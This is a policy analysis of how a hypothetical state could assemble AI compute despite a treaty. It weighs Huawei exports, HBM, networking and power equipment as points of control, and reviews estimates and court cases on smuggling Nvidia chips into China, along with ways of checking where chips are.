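China is the only state outside Pax Silica with a large accelerator industry. Huawei leads a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. So far the campaign has produced many more offers than confirmed sales.

In July 2025 Huawei was offering customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips, the Bangkok Post reports. None of the talks had led to a final deal. Huawei had also pursued a project in Malaysia with about 3,000 Ascend chips, but said it had not shipped any there. It was keeping its better 910C chips for Chinese customers, though it offered foreign customers remote access to a system in China that contained them.

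By September 2026 Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a government project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million). Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Huawei was also bidding to build a data centre for Egypt's government, and American officials were preparing a rival bid. If Malaysia spent the project's whole budget on chips at $30,000 each, it would get about 16,000, roughly a sixth of the number the haven wants. It would get fewer if the budget also had to pay for buildings and staff.

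Huawei says it can't export many more chips. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in September that the company lacked the capacity to meet even Chinese demand and had no plan for a full expansion abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, he said it supplies limited volumes to "some countries where demand is particularly strong". He did not name the countries or give a number. Huawei has also raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60%, which it would struggle to do if chips were plentiful. This suggests the shortage is real, though Huawei might exaggerate it to please Chinese customers or avoid American attention.

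Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Each chip does about 10^15 8-bit operations a second, half the H100's rate, so a haven would need 200,000 of them, or about 27% of the year's target, to match 100,000 H100s. It might need more, because the 950PR's slow memory makes it better suited to running models than to training them.

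Huawei is unlikely to sell so many chips abroad in an ordinary commercial deal while Chinese companies are waiting for them. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the better 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, so Chinese customers already place orders of nearly this size. Beijing could still decide to supply a haven for political reasons, but the haven would have to offer something Beijing values more than another such data centre at home.

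A treaty with very low limits could fail long before this. Suppose Huawei sold a small country 3,000 older chips, each a third as fast as an H100. At 40% of peak speed, they would need almost 25 years to complete the example run of 3 × 10^26 operations, but only about a month to reach the MIRI limit of 10^24. The exports Huawei has already discussed are too small to support a frontier project, but some are large enough to break a strict halt.

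American law gives the coalition little control over sales of Chinese chips. In 2025 US officials warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate American export rules, arguing that the chip had been made with American technology. Malaysia continued to consider the chip. The warning might deter a bank or a multinational with business in the United States, but it would probably matter less to a haven that already expected sanctions. The United States also cannot send inspectors into a Chinese factory to stop a shipment.

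China has the legal means to stop its own exporters. In October 2025 it announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule much like the American one. It suspended the measure a month later after a deal with Washington. If China joined the coalition, it could apply similar controls to Ascend chips and require foreign buyers to say where they would install them.

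If China stayed outside, Chinese companies could carry out the forbidden training at home, which would be a bigger problem for the coalition than a haven. A haven would mainly help firms like the one in the example, whose own government had signed. China might equip such a firm for money or influence, or to weaken a treaty that it saw as an American attempt to hold it back. Xu's comments suggest that Chinese industry already sees chip controls that way. He said, "We cannot accept a destiny where our fate is determined by others", and called complete self-sufficiency in chips the way forward for Huawei and for China (reported in French in Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*).

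## Memory, networking and power equipment as further points of control

Huawei and other Chinese accelerator makers have struggled to get enough memory to increase their output. They raised their prices by 20% to 50% in 2026 as memory costs rose, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. A coalition that can't stop shipments of Chinese chips might still be able to limit their production by withholding memory. It might also withhold the switches that connect chips or the transformers that supply their power. These parts are good chokepoints if few firms make them, they have no substitutes, the haven has no stockpile, and a ban would do little harm to people outside AI.

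### High-bandwidth memory

An H100 can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its memory, according to the specifications in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Its processor has to do about 300 operations per byte read to avoid waiting for data. Training can often reach that ratio because the chip uses each weight on thousands of words at once. Running a model for a single user depends more on memory speed, since the chip may have to read every weight to produce one word.

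Training also takes a lot of memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, which covers the weight itself, its current adjustment and a running record of earlier adjustments. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes, the full memory of 200 H100s, before any training text was loaded.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets its speed from stacked memory chips, with thousands of tiny connections running up through the stack. A stack of HBM3E, the generation that now brings in most of the revenue, can transfer about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. An ordinary desktop memory module transfers about 45 gigabytes a second, so matching one stack would take 27 of them. A haven could train AI models on gaming graphics cards, which use a cheaper kind of fast memory, but these cards hold less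 data and lack Nvidia's fastest links.

Three companies make nearly all the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, the shares were 64%, 15% and 21%, and no fourth company has entered the table since. Because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, a coalition would need South Korea's cooperation more for memory than for most other parts of an accelerator.

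Memory makers could refuse to supply a haven and still sell everything they produce, because they already have more orders than they can fill. Lapedus, in *SK Hynix' Lead Shrinks In DRAM, HBM*, wrote that HBM suppliers appeared to have sold out for 2026. SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last until 2030, according to ServerNews' *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E*. The shortage extends to ordinary memory, a market that Counterpoint Research found had grown to almost five times its size a year earlier. TrendForce, in *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), expects HBM prices to rise sharply in 2027 after a pause in 2026.

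The United States added HBM to its export controls in December 2024 (Tom's Hardware, *YMTC and CXMT team up to accelerate Chinese domestic HBM production*, 2025). The three makers can no longer sell separate stacks into China, while memory already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for the finished chip. The Standard reports that Chinese chipmakers now look for HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times more.

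Extending the memory rule to the haven in the example would have almost no effect, because its accelerators would arrive with the memory already installed. HBM matters to a small haven mainly because a shortage limits how many accelerators China can make, and therefore how many China might sell.

Reports of Chinese breakthroughs in HBM have tended to run ahead of production. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, was already mass-producing HBM2, an older generation. More than two years later, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Huawei ships accelerators with HBM it designed, but it won't say who makes the memory.

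CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production around the end of 2026. The Standard reports that only 20% to 30% of what it makes is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. People familiar with the company put it three to five years behind the leaders, according to The Tribune's *Chinas CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. The hard part of making HBM3E is stacking eight or twelve thin chips, connecting them and removing the heat. This doesn't require the newest lithography, so the Dutch ban on EUV machines is less of an obstacle than it is for processors. CXMT bought some of its equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research, which had American licences to sell it.

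A haven could manage with memory that is a generation old. The Standard's sources say CXMT's HBM3E performs more like SK Hynix's HBM3, the memory in the H100. The order would also not be large for CXMT. If each of the haven's 100,000 accelerators had six stacks, like the H200, and each stack had eight memory chips, the haven would need 4.8 million good chips. If 500 chips fit on a wafer and one in five ends up in a working stack, CXMT would need 48,000 wafers, and its three factories can process about 300,000 a month.

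CXMT would also need enough machines for stacking and testing, and Chinese customers would want the memory first. The company has less commercial reason to hurry while ordinary memory is so profitable. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Beijing may push CXMT to make HBM anyway. But once China can make HBM reliably, its output would probably be enough to supply a small haven long before it met China's own demand.

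A ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would do very little harm to civilians, because most HBM goes into accelerators and supercomputers. Phones, cars and hospital equipment use ordinary memory.

### Networking equipment

In a typical large training run, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how to adjust every weight to predict its text better. The groups then average their adjustments and apply them. No group can start the next step until the average arrives, so a slow network leaves every chip idle.

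Suppose the firm in the example trains a model of 400 billion weights and spreads each copy over 64 chips. Each chip would have to send roughly 25 gigabytes at each step. Sending that takes half a second at 400 gigabits a second, a common speed for clusters of H100s, and 20 seconds at 10 gigabits a second, the speed of a good office network. If the calculation for each step takes two seconds, the chips on the office network would be idle about nine tenths of the time, and the ninety-day run would take about two and a half years.

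The chips that share a copy of the model need even faster connections, because they exchange partial results many times during each step. Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's NVLink at up to 900 gigabytes a second per chip, compared with 64 for PCIe 4.0, a common standard. Huawei's equivalent, the Unified Bus, links the 384 chips of its CloudMatrix system at less than half the speed of NVLink. A haven that bought complete Nvidia servers would get NVLink inside them, so members could withhold only the equipment that connects the servers to each other.

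The United States has already tried to control chips by the speed of their links. Its October 2022 rule restricted powerful chips only if they could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the United States dropped the speed test and restricted chips by their computing performance. The slower links made it harder for DeepSeek to train V3 on H800s, but its engineers managed by arranging the work so that the chips could calculate while data was on its way.

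Developers can also exchange data less often. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. It did about as well as ordinary training with 500 times less communication. The models were tiny by the standards of the example, so this doesn't prove that a haven could train a leading model over slow cables. But it makes a network ban risky to rely on for a treaty that may have to last for decades.

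A switch passes data between machines. The fastest ones use chips from the American companies Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell, and TSMC makes most of these chips. Arista, Cisco and several Taiwanese firms build the chips into finished switches. Huawei is the main alternative supplier. Delivery normally takes months, though some customers waited about a year during the chip shortage of 2022.

A network that let 1,000 chips communicate at full speed would need about two dozen switches, each with 128 ports of 400 gigabits per second. For 100,000 chips, it would need an extra layer and about 3,900 switches. A reseller could probably obtain two dozen without being questioned, but an order for 3,900 from a country of five million would be conspicuous. The haven could manage with fewer of these switches by building a slower network or combining older equipment.

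**Optical modules.** Copper cables carry data at these speeds for only a few metres. Longer links need an optical module at each end to turn electrical signals into light and back. If the haven used copper between each server and its nearest switch, a full-speed network would need about 2,000 modules for 1,000 chips and 400,000 for 100,000 chips.

Seven of the ten largest makers of optical modules in 2023 were Chinese, and the biggest, Innolight, supplies Nvidia and other American companies. A coalition without China could not count on keeping the modules from a haven, and Beijing could threaten to withhold them from the coalition's own data centres. But the Chinese makers depend on signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell, and on lasers from American and Japanese firms. The United States could restrict those parts, but it would also cut off part of its own supply of modules.

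Phone companies, banks and cloud providers use the same kinds of switches and modules. A ban on the fastest models would cause them some trouble, but a ban on all equipment a haven could use to connect a thousand chips would damage its ordinary internet service.

### Power and cooling

Doubling an H100's 700 watts to allow for the rest of the site gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip, and cooling and electrical losses typically add another 10% to 30%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The estimate is therefore reasonable, if slightly low.

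The table shows what different numbers of H100s would need at that rate, and how long they would take to reach the MIRI draft's threshold for banning new training (10^24 operations) and Belfield's threshold for scrutiny (10^26). The chips run at 40% of peak speed, as in the example.

| H100s | Power for the site | Equipment that could supply it | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
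|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 megawatts | The existing supply of many office buildings | 290 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | One or two transformers of the kind that serve a shopping centre | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | A small substation | 3 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | A high-voltage substation with several large transformers | 7 hours | 29 days |

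A coalition can't prevent a country from finding 1.4 megawatts, because a single large diesel generator of the kind hospitals keep for emergencies can produce that much. Controlling power equipment is therefore nearly useless for a treaty with limits as low as MIRI's. It has some value for a treaty aimed at training runs above 10^26 FLOP, because a haven would want tens of thousands of chips to finish one in a reasonable time, and those chips would need far more power.

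The power a site needs also depends on the type of chip. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Nvidia's B200 performs about 1.6 times as many operations per unit of energy as the H100, while Huawei's Ascend 910B performs about two thirds as many. If the rest of the site's power use scaled in proportion, the haven would need about 90 megawatts with B200s and 210 with 910Bs. Power controls would therefore constrain the haven most if it already had to rely on older or Chinese chips.

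**Gas turbines.** New power stations are hard to get quickly. GE Vernova (2026), the American turbine maker, expected to reach an annual output of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter and aims for 30 in 2030. By the end of that quarter, customers had ordered or reserved 122 gigawatts, according to Boursorama's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). That is about six years' output at the current rate. Its main rivals in large turbines are Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Siemens Energy had €164 billion of orders in November 2026, almost four times its annual revenue, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy* (2026), though this includes grid equipment and wind turbines.

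Some large turbines now take more than five years to arrive, and smaller ones take 18 to 36 months, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). The same article reports worldwide orders in 2025 for 846 turbines totaling about 100 gigawatts, an average of 119 megawatts each. One or two turbines of that size would supply the haven's 140 megawatts. At a recent price of $3,000 a kilowatt, that capacity would cost $420 million, about a seventh of the assumed price of the chips.

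GE Vernova has only about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). With so few, it should know who they are, and it would lose very little by refusing one because others are waiting in the queue.

The haven in the example already has plenty of electricity, and its government could free up more by paying a large factory to close for ninety days. Many aluminium smelters use more than 140 megawatts and have the transformers and cables to receive that much power.

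A haven short of grid power could rent small generators. xAI built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days in 2024, and ran it partly on portable gas turbines while it waited for a bigger grid connection. It powered a cluster the size of the haven's without waiting five years for a turbine, though it had access to American gas pipelines and a large rental market, which a small state might lack. Solar panels and batteries, supplied mainly by China, would be another option.

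**Transformers and switchgear.** A 140-megawatt site would draw power from high-voltage lines and need large transformers to lower the voltage. It would also need switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers that control the supply and cut it off during a fault. A 2025 survey reported in POWER's *Transformers in 2026* found average American waits of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. Waits for the largest had reached four years by May 2026, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). The smaller distribution transformers that would serve a thousand chips had become easier to get.

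Data centres are adding to the demand. Their purchases of electrical equipment have risen 80% since 2025, according to the supplier Hubbell (Penrod 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). GE Vernova took more than $5 billion of data-centre orders for its grid and electrical equipment in the first half of 2026, over twice its total for all of 2025.

A rich buyer may be able to avoid the long wait for transformers. pv magazine describes developers who pay extra for places in a factory's schedule before choosing a site, and others who refurbish old transformers. POWER reports that some brokers see no real shortage and blame buyers for looking in too few places. Brokers have an interest in saying so, but a haven needs only a few transformers, and one good broker might find them. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova compete with South Korean, Indian and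 Chinese makers, and China makes more transformers than any other country. A coalition that included China could enforce a refusal to sell much more effectively than one that did not.

The queue for power equipment may delay the haven more than a formal ban would. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it was short of buildings with power. A haven that bought its chips before ordering a new substation could have the same problem, which would give members time to find the project and act. The delay would help only if the haven had failed to plan ahead. The queue may also shorten. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects waits for gas turbines to start falling by 2027, as new factories open.

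A general ban on large transformers would be cruel, because if one failed in a country under the ban, a city could lose part of its electricity supply for months. Many transformers in use worldwide are past their intended lifespan, and makers can't replace them fast enough, according to Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*. Fazal (2026), in *Global Transformer Shortage in 2026*, reports that the shortage is already disrupting schedules for renewable energy and transmission lines. Treaty members could allow replacements for the public grid, but the government could install them at a data centre instead, because a transformer that suits one would often suit the other.

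**Cooling** is the weakest point of control. All 140 megawatts end up as heat, and a haven on the coast could remove it by warming about 3.3 tonnes of seawater a second by 10°C. Power stations routinely use far more. The newest Nvidia racks need liquid cooling plates and special pumps, which fewer firms make, but H100s can run on chilled air. Many companies in many countries make the chillers, and they also supply hospitals and shopping centres.

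### Ranking the components against a small haven

The table ranks the components by how much restricting each one would add to an accelerator ban against the haven in the example. It assumes that the haven wants 100,000 chips, has enough grid electricity and has not yet built the site.

| Rank and component | Who could refuse | The haven's best alternative | Wait for a new order | Harm to civilians from a ban | Use if the haven gets accelerators anyway |
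|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. HBM | South Korea, United States | Chinese HBM, once it exists in volume | Makers had sold out for 2026 | Very low | None |
| 2. Fast switches | United States, Taiwan | Huawei, slower switches, less communication | Usually months | Low to moderate | Some, for a large cluster |
| 3. Large transformers and switchgear | Europe, Japan, South Korea, United States, China | Refurbished units, or a closed factory's substation | About two and a half to four years | High | Some, if the site needs a new substation |
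| 4. Optical modules | China, with American and Japanese parts makers | Older modules, or more copper | Usually months | Low to moderate | Some, if China cooperates |
| 5. Gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | The existing grid, or rented generators | 18 months to over five years | High | Little |
| 6. Cooling plant | Many countries | Another maker, or seawater | Usually months | High | Very little |

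HBM ranks first because controlling it limits China, the most likely rival supplier of accelerators, although denying it to the haven directly would be pointless. If China joined the coalition, it could refuse to sell the finished accelerators, so HBM would fall to the bottom and fast switches would rank first. The order of the middle rows depends a lot on the haven. Controls on transformers and turbines would be more useful against a state with no spare power, and almost useless against one that already had an empty data centre.

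If the haven buys its accelerators second-hand or from smugglers, HBM gives the coalition no further control. A ban on networking equipment would be the most useful remaining step, especially if the chips arrived in small lots from different sellers and the haven had to connect them itself. But the networking equipment for a large cluster is easier to replace than an accelerator, and the haven could look for it while collecting the chips.

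Members would probably gain more from monitoring these orders than from banning them. A firm with no factory that orders several large transformers and thousands of fast switches is almost certainly planning a data centre. Its suppliers could tell their governments months or years before satellites could detect any heat. Monitoring would not reveal a cluster of a thousand chips, because its orders for switches and transformers would look like those of any other buyer.

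## How many chips smuggling could deliver to a haven

Smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand AI chips into China since the United States tightened its export controls in late 2023. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI is 90% confident that the total lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate covers only hardware that smugglers physically moved into China, not chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

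A small haven would have less money and fewer brokers than China. But even 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents, enough to exceed the MIRI limit of 10^24 operations in less than five days.

### How Epoch AI reached its figure

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, by counting chips diverted from the legal market and by counting smuggled chips sold in China.

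To count the chips leaving the legal market, it collected allegations of diversion, which is the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer or country that may not have it. Indictments and news investigations covering 2024 and 2025 gave a total of about 157,000 chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Two cases made up nearly nine tenths of this, one involving servers from the American maker Supermicro and the other the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed. Epoch AI left out attempts that were known to have failed, and then adjusted the total roughly like this:

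chips smuggled = chips in known allegations × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

Epoch AI ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each input from a range, and the middle values illustrate the method. It assumed that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, as did anywhere from none to all of the chips that Megaspeed may be missing. Adding the midpoints of those ranges to the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. A 20% discount for inaccurate reporting reduces that to about 150,000. If investigators and journalists find only a quarter of all smuggling, the real total is around 600,000. The simulation's median was 530,000.

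The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which is close to a guess. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25%, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest detection rates of 25% and 33%. It used a range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. If the other inputs stay at their midpoints, a 10% rate would mean about 1.5 million smuggled H100-equivalents, and an 80% rate about 190,000.

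A shipment counts as detected here if anyone eventually finds out about it. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can trace earlier shipments through the accounts, although the chips in those shipments are already in use by then.

For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number each sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

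Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined range is narrower than either original range. This narrowing would be fully justified only if the two estimates were likely to be wrong for unrelated reasons, but both rely on press reports and they share five cases. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

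### How it compares with other evidence

CNAS's earlier report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could have been as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist drew on reports from six news outlets and on their own search of three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

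ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total by the end of 2025 | 90% range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 chips | Not estimated | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 H100-equivalents | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

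Epoch AI has a higher total mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in 2025, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The three estimates are less independent than the table might suggest, since ChinaTalk borrowed one year's figure from CNAS and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method. They are also sensitive to single events. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges.

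Trade records provide a more independent check, but they are hard to interpret. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched shipping data for restricted Nvidia chips listed by name. It found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 chips, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, and its search would miss most smugglers because they would not label the chips honestly.

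### What courts have established, and how long it took

Guilty pleas account for only a small part of the chips in these estimates. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling after trying to send $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and Hong Kong, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). The US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers linked to China. Authorities arrested Hsu about seven months after the scheme began and stopped roughly $100 million worth of chips from leaving. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips that got through, based on the plea deal.

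The Supermicro case is much larger and took much longer to come out. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, and they charged three men in March 2026, about 29 months later. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors allege that a company in South-east Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. When a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the real ones had allegedly gone to China and been replaced with thousands of dummies.

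One of the three, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice (The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea establishes only his own part, not how many servers reached China or what the other two men did. Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang is a fugitive (Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). Prosecutors have not charged the company itself (Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*).

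The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips rests partly on a count of them, though no court has found that it did. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That would leave about 50,000 unaccounted for. ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of Megaspeed's servers went on to a company in Shanghai.

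Others dispute this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had studied Megaspeed's chips and "counted every one" (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country, and Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to make an inventory (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*). Singapore's prime minister said investigators had questioned a former Megaspeed executive and released her because they had no basis to prosecute, though their inquiry into the company continues (The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*).

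Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that American officials asked Nvidia for Megaspeed's sales records in May 2025, as part of an investigation that began in 2024, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026. Companies on the list need a licence to receive American exports. The department expects to refuse most such licences, so Megaspeed will probably get no more American chips, but the listing does not help locate the 50,000 that may be missing.

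Chip smuggling is slow to detect, partly because a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Most of this happens outside the United States, where American investigators have little authority. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is also short of staff. CNAS estimated that smugglers in only three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, compared with an annual enforcement budget of $55 million. Detection also depends partly on luck. Taiwan's coast guard came across a suspected sale of 74 Nvidia B300 servers to China while investigating drug smugglers, according to UDN's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤*. One of the defendants, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, denies the charges.

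A supplier coalition might act faster, because it could stop sales on suspicion instead of waiting for proof. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed 17 months before the American government did, without needing a court's approval. But stopping sales early would hurt some innocent buyers, so the coalition would need a way for them to clear their names.

### How many chips a small haven could get

The smuggling cases suggest how many chips a haven might smuggle in. The table compares each of several quantities of chips with the reported shipment closest in size. As before, the chips run at 40% of peak speed.

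| H100-equivalents | Why a haven might want this many | Nearest reported case | How solid the report is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | To reach the MIRI limit in ninety days | Chinese companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time from one dealer | The dealer's claim to the New York Times |
| 6,600 | 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for China | More than 8,000 chips went to Russia in six months | Bloomberg report |
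| 32,000 | To reach Belfield's threshold in ninety days | About 29,000 in the Supermicro servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 | Prosecutors' allegation; number inferred from the value |
| 100,000 | To complete the example run in ninety days | About 141,000 in all the servers in the Supermicro case | Prosecutors' allegation; Epoch AI assumes that half to all reached China |

A few hundred chips would be a routine order for the kind of dealer that already exists in China. Members of a treaty with the MIRI limits therefore cannot count on keeping the number of smuggled chips in a rich haven below the dangerous level, and would have to find the chips before the haven finished using them.

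Smuggling several thousand chips also looks achievable. The Russian shipments are the closest comparison, because Russia, like a haven, has no leading accelerator industry and bought through another country. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites Bloomberg's report that the chips were worth $300 million and passed through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A small state would lack Russia's long experience evading sanctions, but it could hire experienced brokers, and its own customs officers would let the chips in.

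A dealer near the middle of Epoch AI's assumed range sells about 1,600 chips a year. At that rate, the haven would need roughly four dealers to obtain 6,600 H100s in a year and more than sixty to obtain 100,000. If each dealer had a 25% chance of being found out, investigators would have about a 68% chance of discovering at least one of the four, and would be practically certain to discover at least one of the sixty. These percentages are only a rough guide, because Epoch AI's 25% is a share of all smuggled chips and not a risk per dealer, but they show how much harder it is to hide the larger purchase.

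The haven might instead find one very large source. If the Supermicro allegations are true, a single front company bought more computing power than the haven in the example wants. But prosecutors say the company had help from inside the server maker, and the purchases took about two years. The haven could not count on finding similar help, especially now that companies are watching for it.

Rising prices suggest that smuggling has become harder. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled servers sold for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. By October 2026, a rack of B300 chips that cost about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China, or 4.7 times as much, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. During the year, Nvidia had also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its chips by more than half. Growing Chinese demand may explain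 part of the price rise, and a single sale is weak evidence. But if the haven had to pay the same premium on chips with an assumed normal price of $30,000 each, it would spend about $920 million on 6,600 chips or about $14 billion on 100,000. A large sovereign fund could easily afford the smaller purchase, but its managers would probably hesitate over the larger one.

Whether China joined the treaty would affect how many chips the haven could get. If China stayed outside, the haven would have to outbid Chinese companies for the same smuggled chips. If China joined and stopped buying, brokers would lose their best customers and might offer the haven lower prices. Selling restricted American chips is currently legal inside China, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese government that wanted the treaty to work could ban the trade and seize the dealers' stock, which would otherwise be a ready supply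 for the haven.

### Location checks

Governments would catch diversion sooner if chips regularly proved where they were. The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

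greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 kilometres per millisecond ÷ 2

A chip that responds in 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A chip moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shanghai, about 3,700 kilometres away, would take at least 37 milliseconds to respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur. Its new owner could delay the response to make the chip seem farther away, but could make it seem nearer only by copying its key to a device closer to the server. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early paper on the idea from the Washington think tank IAPS, concludes that this method is less precise than GPS but harder to fake.

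The method works less well for a haven near a member state. At 300 kilometres, the minimum delay is only 3 milliseconds, and an ordinary network can easily add that much within one country. Members would need many trusted servers close to the data centres, and might still struggle to tell which side of a narrow strait a chip is on.

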